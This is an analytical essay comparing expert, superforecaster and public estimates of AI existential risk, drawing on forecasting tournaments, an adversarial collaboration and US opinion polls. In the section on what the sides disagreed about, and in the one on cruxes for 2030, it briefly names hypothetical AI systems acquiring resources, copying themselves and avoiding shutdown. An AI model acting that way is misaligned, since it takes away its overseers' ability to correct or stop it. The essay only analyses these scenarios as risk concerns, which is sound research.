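About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions. The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Measured in log-odds, the two groups disagreed more about the near future than about later dates.

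*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, so the two must have started about as far apart as they finished. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few minds changed even among the most active participants.

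The experts' higher estimates don't come mainly from greater confidence that AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. That narrows the log-odds gap only from 2.20 to 1.84. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, and the gap was 0.89. (This survey defined extinction slightly differently and didn't specify AI as the cause.)

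Superforecasters and experts both still thought AI deserved more attention. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. As in the EA Survey, how highly people prioritised AI did not reliably show how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

### How far to trust either group

Both groups in the tournament included people with and without ties to effective altruism. About 42% of the experts, across all subjects, had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A comparison of committed effective altruists with people who had no connection to the movement might have shown a wider gap.

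Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One reader of the results suggested that an expert who spends months on a forecasting tournament about the end of the world is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments for AI risk. Taking part was less unusual for superforecasters, who already forecast as a hobby. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction is also close to the 5% median that AI researchers gave for a broader outcome in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

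Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, seems to favour the sceptics. People who scored well tended to give lower risks, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. But the top fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, since they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The superforecasters are a small social group that has discussed forecasting for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than good judgement.

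Not all skilled forecasters agree with the superforecasters, either. Hadshar lists estimates from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users put the chance of a comparable AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4% and the chance of extinction at 1.9%. The extinction figure is five times the superforecasters' and closer to the experts'.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suspected that many tournament participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and by then having forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could settle anything so complicated.

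In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether closer engagement would help resolve the disagreement. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change either side's mind. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the wider EA community referred the eleven concerned experts, whom the organisers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%.

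The two sides had eight weeks of online debate, with one-to-one video calls every fortnight. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
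| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, it shrank by only about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The sceptics' median rose slightly, although their mean fell.

Argument probably contributed little to the small convergence. No concerned participant raised their estimate. Six lowered theirs, and three of them attributed the change to the political and public reaction to GPT-4. One of those three made by far the largest reported cut, from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now looked more likely. Another participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

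That last revision was possible because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly. The definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count. The concerned group's 20% therefore isn't comparable with the 25% median from the 2026 Summit survey, which also counted permanent disempowerment.

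FRI picked participants because they disagreed, so the gap of 20 percentage points does not measure how much the communities differ from other people. The recruitment targets alone would have produced a large gap, since a person at 1% and a person at 10% are already 2.4 apart in log-odds.

At least half of the project's sceptics still put the probability of existential catastrophe, and so presumably of extinction, at 0.10% or less in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new models had clearly not persuaded most of them that the risk was serious, although their estimates may have changed by smaller amounts since 2022.

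### What the two sides disagreed about

The disagreement probably wasn't mainly due to misunderstanding. In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for itself.

Sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong, and that killing everyone would be very hard because people live in many remote places. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group replied that survival would require many things to go right. Companies would have to solve a hard alignment problem while competing with one another, and gaining resources and avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with almost any goal.

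Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Neither comparison settles much, because AI systems, unlike an invading species, have developers who can test and change them, and a technology that outperformed people at most thinking would be very different from ordinary technological change.

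Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

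The difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the disagreement. When FRI asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the median answer was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried experts. The log-odds gap was 3.84, well below the gap for existential catastrophe but still very large.

The gap almost disappeared when the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and widened the outcome to include halving the population or making people's lives very bad. The sceptics then had a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, a log-odds gap of 0.44. Because the deadline and the outcome changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. But many of these sceptics did expect AI to do great harm eventually, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

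### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, short-term questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and what their risk estimate would be if it was.

One of the questions whose answers would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities appearing.

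Even so, the answer would do little to narrow the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would, on average, reduce the difference between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They estimated that any single short-term crux could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement.

Two examples from the study show why a fairly informative question can leave people so far apart:

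- A concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. They see a 20% chance of some event that would lower it to 6.2%, and if the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.
- A sceptic puts the risk at 1%. They see a 20% chance of some event that would raise it to 3.37%, and otherwise their estimate falls to 0.41%. The average is again 1%.

If the alarming event happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples but stays below 4%, the lowest initial estimate in the concerned group.

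The two sides also mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth and many measures of AI ability mattered surprisingly little to either group. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The organisers thought this was mainly because such a shift would suggest important new evidence, though people may also follow their friends.

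FRI didn't ask what people would believe if several cruxes came true together, so 5–10% is not a limit on how much the gap could narrow by 2030. Three or four alarming surprises might greatly raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk.

### The forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

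| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, about ten years too late, and the experts expected it in 2030, about five years too late.

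On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so they are not independent. The evidence therefore favours the experts by far less than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios.

The experts' advantage didn't extend to other technologies. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. These experts were not the ones who made the AI forecasts, but the result suggests that specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI.

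The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. These results are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, and someone could be poor at predicting hydrogen prices and still understand AI well.

The resolved forecasts therefore favour the worried side on how fast AI would improve, but so far they provide little evidence about how dangerous it will be. In the 2023 project, sceptics and concerned experts already agreed that powerful AI was very likely this century. A sceptic who accepts that it will come sooner may still think killing everyone would be too hard for it. But faster progress should worry anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on slow progress.

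The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

FRI now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly rounds of questions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The panel began in summer 2025, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT, but it could show whether people change their minds from now on.

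That requires repeated questions, and FRI first repeated one in the panel's eighth round. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that round covered AI's overall impact on society and when AGI would arrive. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that in the ninth round, panellists estimated the chance of a disaster killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and as a direct result of AI.

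The panel's question uses the same death toll as the 2022 tournament's, but the panel's answers can be fairly compared with the tournament medians of 2.13% and 12% only if the deadline and the five-year window for the deaths also match, and if "directly caused by AI" covers the same events as the tournament's question. The panel's experts also include economists and technologists, so a lower median could reflect the different mix of experts rather than a change in views.

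Even within the panel, the exact form of a question matters. After publishing its early results, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of a question about scenarios for AI progress, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*. The question involved predicting other people's judgements rather than giving one's own probability. A worried expert who knows that most colleagues are calmer could therefore give a low number and still have a high p(doom).

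## Measuring the public: concern, probability and priority

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability of AI catastrophe. They usually ask how concerned people are, whether they think AI is likely to end humanity, or which political issues matter most to them. The answers can differ for the same person, who can, for example, be very concerned about AI but think it unlikely to end humanity or rank other issues above it.

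*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI as a top issue.

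That means about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 / 27) treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 / 73). Rounding makes both shares approximate, but saying that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make very little difference to how voters rank AI as an issue.

### General concern about AI

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare. The best regular series on general concern comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

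| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 figures aren't a strict baseline, because that year's question opened with a description of computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. The December 2022 survey used today's wording, but it began 12 days after ChatGPT's release. The two results are only a point apart, so unless the new wording hid a change, ChatGPT had barely affected this measure by mid-December 2022.

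The 14-point jump came between then and early August 2023. GPT-4, the pause letters and the statement on extinction risk all came out in that period, and they could have contributed as much to the jump as ChatGPT did. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by 5, so much of the change probably came from people with mixed feelings.

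Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since, but this may partly reflect the answer options. Someone who leaned slightly towards concern in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Answers to questions about harm have changed more. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion also fell, from 18% to 11%, so some of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

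The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has a baseline from before ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, ran it in 2021 and again in 2023, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on 3,500 responses from nationally representative samples. According to the institute's summary, Americans' expectations of harm from AI rose between the two years. Respondents in 2023 were also more inclined to attribute minds to AI systems and to care about how people treat those systems. A rise in concern about AI can therefore include concern for the welfare of AI systems, which is unrelated to p(doom).

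### Worry about the end of the human race

Monmouth University has asked Americans how worried they are that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In 2015, 44% were very or somewhat worried, 28% were not too worried and 27% were not at all worried. In the next poll, 55% were worried (Monmouth University, 2023).

The second poll surveyed 805 people by phone in late January 2023. If the 2015 sample was about as large, the 11-point rise is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rise also came before GPT-4 and the pause letters. Pollsters can't tell how much of it came before ChatGPT, because they have only two polls, eight years apart. In the second poll, 60% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems.

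Opinions about AI's effect on jobs and quality of life barely changed between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls. Monmouth also repeated a question from 1987, when 39% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 20% thought it would do more good. AI Impacts, which keeps a list of such polls, gives the 2023 figures as 41% and 9%. The share expecting mostly harm had hardly changed in 36 years, even as fear for humanity's survival grew.

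The polling firm YouGov has asked a similar question much more often, but it started only after ChatGPT's release. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults this question on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
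|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from a summary by MarketingProfs, and both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). In the latest full reading, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens, of whom 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

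Concern in spring 2026 was therefore almost the same as three years earlier. The dip in between was probably real, because the rise from 36% to 45% is more than three standard errors if the 2024 poll's margin of error was similar to the 2026 poll's 3.8 points. The series shows a sharp increase in fear of extinction if it starts in late 2024 rather than April 2023.

The total can also stay stable while concern changes in opposite directions, or by different amounts, among different groups. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would add about 5 points to the national figure. The total may therefore have risen since the spring, unless concern has fallen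 among moderates.

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Polls from those weeks may reflect a temporary peak in concern.

### What "likely" and "moderate risk" mean

YouGov asked about concern, which depends on more than probability. A person may be very concerned about extinction because they think it probable, or because it would be terrible even at odds of one in a thousand. Another person may think extinction quite likely but too far off to worry about. YouGov's 45% is therefore not the share of Americans with a high p(doom), and it can't be converted into that share.

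Verbal categories of risk come closer to a probability, but respondents have to decide what the words mean. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added the three together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

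The respondent in the middle of this distribution chose "moderate risk", since 37% chose something higher and 37% did not choose any of the three. The public's median p(doom) in this poll is therefore whatever probability that person had in mind. The mean depends even more on the translation:

| Answer | Share | Cautious translation | Alarming translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 17% | 90% | 99% |
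| Significant risk | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 1% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 37% | 0% | 5% |
| Implied mean | | about 18% | about 38% |
| Implied median | | 1% | 30% |

The probabilities in the last two columns are invented, but neither set is absurd. A doctor could use "moderate risk" in its normal sense for a 1% chance of death during surgery, and a weather forecaster could use it for a 30% chance of a storm.

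Asking for a number removes that problem, but the answers can depend heavily on the method. Karger and colleagues lowered college graduates' answers by a factor of nearly a million by changing how they asked, which is enough to turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, and someone who wants to say "very unlikely" on a percentage scale will often pick 1% or 5%, which inflates the public's estimates of small risks. People also sometimes say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If a fifth of respondents did that and everyone else averaged 5%, the mean would be 14%.

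Even polls that use a plain word like "likely" can get very different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, most of the 1,770 adults surveyed thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity (Android Central, 2025). In Jain's poll seven months later, only 27% of voters thought extinction likely. A change in opinion that large isn't plausible, because YouGov's own measure of concern held steady over that period. The polls differed in population, since one covered adults and the other voters, and in wording, since destroying humanity may sound less final than making it extinct.

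The Yahoo poll also shows that many people hold these opinions loosely. In it, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half expected AI to destroy humanity, at least 11% must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since people could destroy themselves with fairly unintelligent AI weapons, but most AI safety researchers worry about a very different scenario.

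Low familiarity with AI can raise or lower measured concern. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents weren't sure how concerned they were about extinction, which lowers the share who count as concerned. Leaving them out doesn't change the trend here, since the share concerned is then 54% for 2026 and 53% for April 2023. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have overrated it.

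Experience with chatbots hasn't reassured the public as a whole. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 (the wording changed slightly), while general concern stayed flat.

Question wording affects the results so much that comparing published headlines can produce almost any trend. In May 2023, HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reported a Reuters poll in which 61% of 4,415 adults said AI poses risks to humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Comparing that 73% with YouGov's 46% from April 2023 suggests a rise of 27 points, while comparing Politico's 63% with the Reuters 61% suggests no change. Only YouGov's repeated question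 is a fair test, and it shows no change between April 2023 and spring 2026.

Rethink Priorities, which also runs the EA Survey, tried to fix some of these problems in April 2023. It polled 2,444 American adults and weighted the answers to match the national population. It asked separately about worry and the likelihood of extinction, both within 10 years and within 50 for the latter. Repeating those questions would show whether people had come to see the risk as larger or only as closer.

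### How highly the public ranks AI

People tend to be less concerned about extinction than about other possible harms from AI. In a spring 2026 YouGov survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race. A larger share were very concerned about each of the 15 other harms in the survey, including deepfakes (63%, the highest), the replacement of human jobs (45%) and the reinforcement of social biases (37%, the lowest). Americans also tend to fear people who use AI more than AI itself. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

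When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, AI ranked fifth by the share who were concerned. People mention AI less often when they have no list to choose from. Asked to name the three most likely causes of extinction over the next century, about 9% of British adults mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear weapons. AI researchers also rarely mention extinction unless asked about it.

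Many people can therefore fear AI and still rank it low as a priority. Voters weigh AI against prices, healthcare and immigration, which affect them now and which politicians already argue about. Some may think that nothing they do will change what AI companies build. Others may have called extinction likely without that belief much affecting their other views. Jain's figures are consistent with all these explanations.

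### Support for slowing down or pausing

Far more people support a pause than treat AI as a political priority. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% wanted to pause development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. The 6% who rank AI among their top two issues would make up at most about an eighth of the pause's supporters. Politicians may lose few votes by ignoring the rest.

The level of support depends heavily on what pollsters offer as the alternative:

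| Date | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| August 2023 | Slowing AI development down | 82% |
| 2023 | A ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| September 2026 | A pause on more advanced models | 48% |
| September 2026 | Slowing AI development is a good thing | 55% |

The 69% comes from the same poll of 20,810 adults that began YouGov's series. Its question mentioned that over a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". This wording probably made people more likely to agree. The 82%, which Humanist Perspectives attributes to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, is the share who preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up. The 63% is from the AIMS survey. The 48% who supported a pause three years after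 the YouGov poll isn't directly comparable with the 69%, because the later question asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 22% didn't know.

The last two figures in the table come from polls taken within a week of each other. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of 1,277 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing AI down would be good, and 13% that it would be bad. Among people who took a side, 81% favoured a slowdown, compared with Politico's 61% for a pause. Some of the gap is probably because a slowdown is a milder policy than a pause. CBS News similarly found that most Americans wanted development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop completely.

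People also give answers that would be hard to combine in a policy. Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Someone can want the United States to develop AI both safely and faster than China, but a government might have to choose between these goals if it slowed its own companies down.

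### Which public figures can be compared with p(doom)

Trends in Pew's question about concern and excitement, Monmouth's about worry and YouGov's about concern can help show whether the public became more worried at about the same time as specialists did, but the answers can't be compared with the communities' probabilities. Public support for a pause is better compared with the communities' advocacy, and AI's rank among political issues with the EA Survey's ratings of causes.

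Only questions about likelihood can be compared with p(doom), and only roughly. If "likely" means more than 50%, then Jain's 27% is the share of voters above that level. The share was similar in the 2026 Summit survey of people who work on existential risk, where the upper quartile was 50%, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 50% or more.

| Level of risk | American public, 2026 | Summit respondents, 2026 |
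|---|---|---|
| About half or more | 27% call extinction "likely" | At least 25% answered 50% or more |
| Very high | 17% say AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity | 15% answered 70% or more |

Taken literally, the table suggests that ordinary Americans are about as likely to hold extreme views on AI risk as people who work on it professionally. The public might even look more worried, because the Summit question also covered permanent disempowerment and disasters unrelated to AI, which would raise its respondents' estimates, though its 2100 cutoff would lower them. Both groups would look much more worried than AI researchers, only 9% of whom gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 50% or more in 2022.

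The same words probably don't reflect the same beliefs in all these groups. A Summit respondent who typed 70% had probably thought about the number before, while a member of the public who chose "almost certainly" may have been expressing alarm, distrust of AI companies or a general feeling that things are going badly. The table also omits each group's median, which was 25% for the Summit and could be anywhere from 1% to 30% for the public.

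A fair comparison would ask a national sample and the communities the same question, with the same deadline and answer format. The public's percentages might still be too high because of how people handle small probabilities, but a constant error would affect comparisons of changes much less than comparisons of levels.
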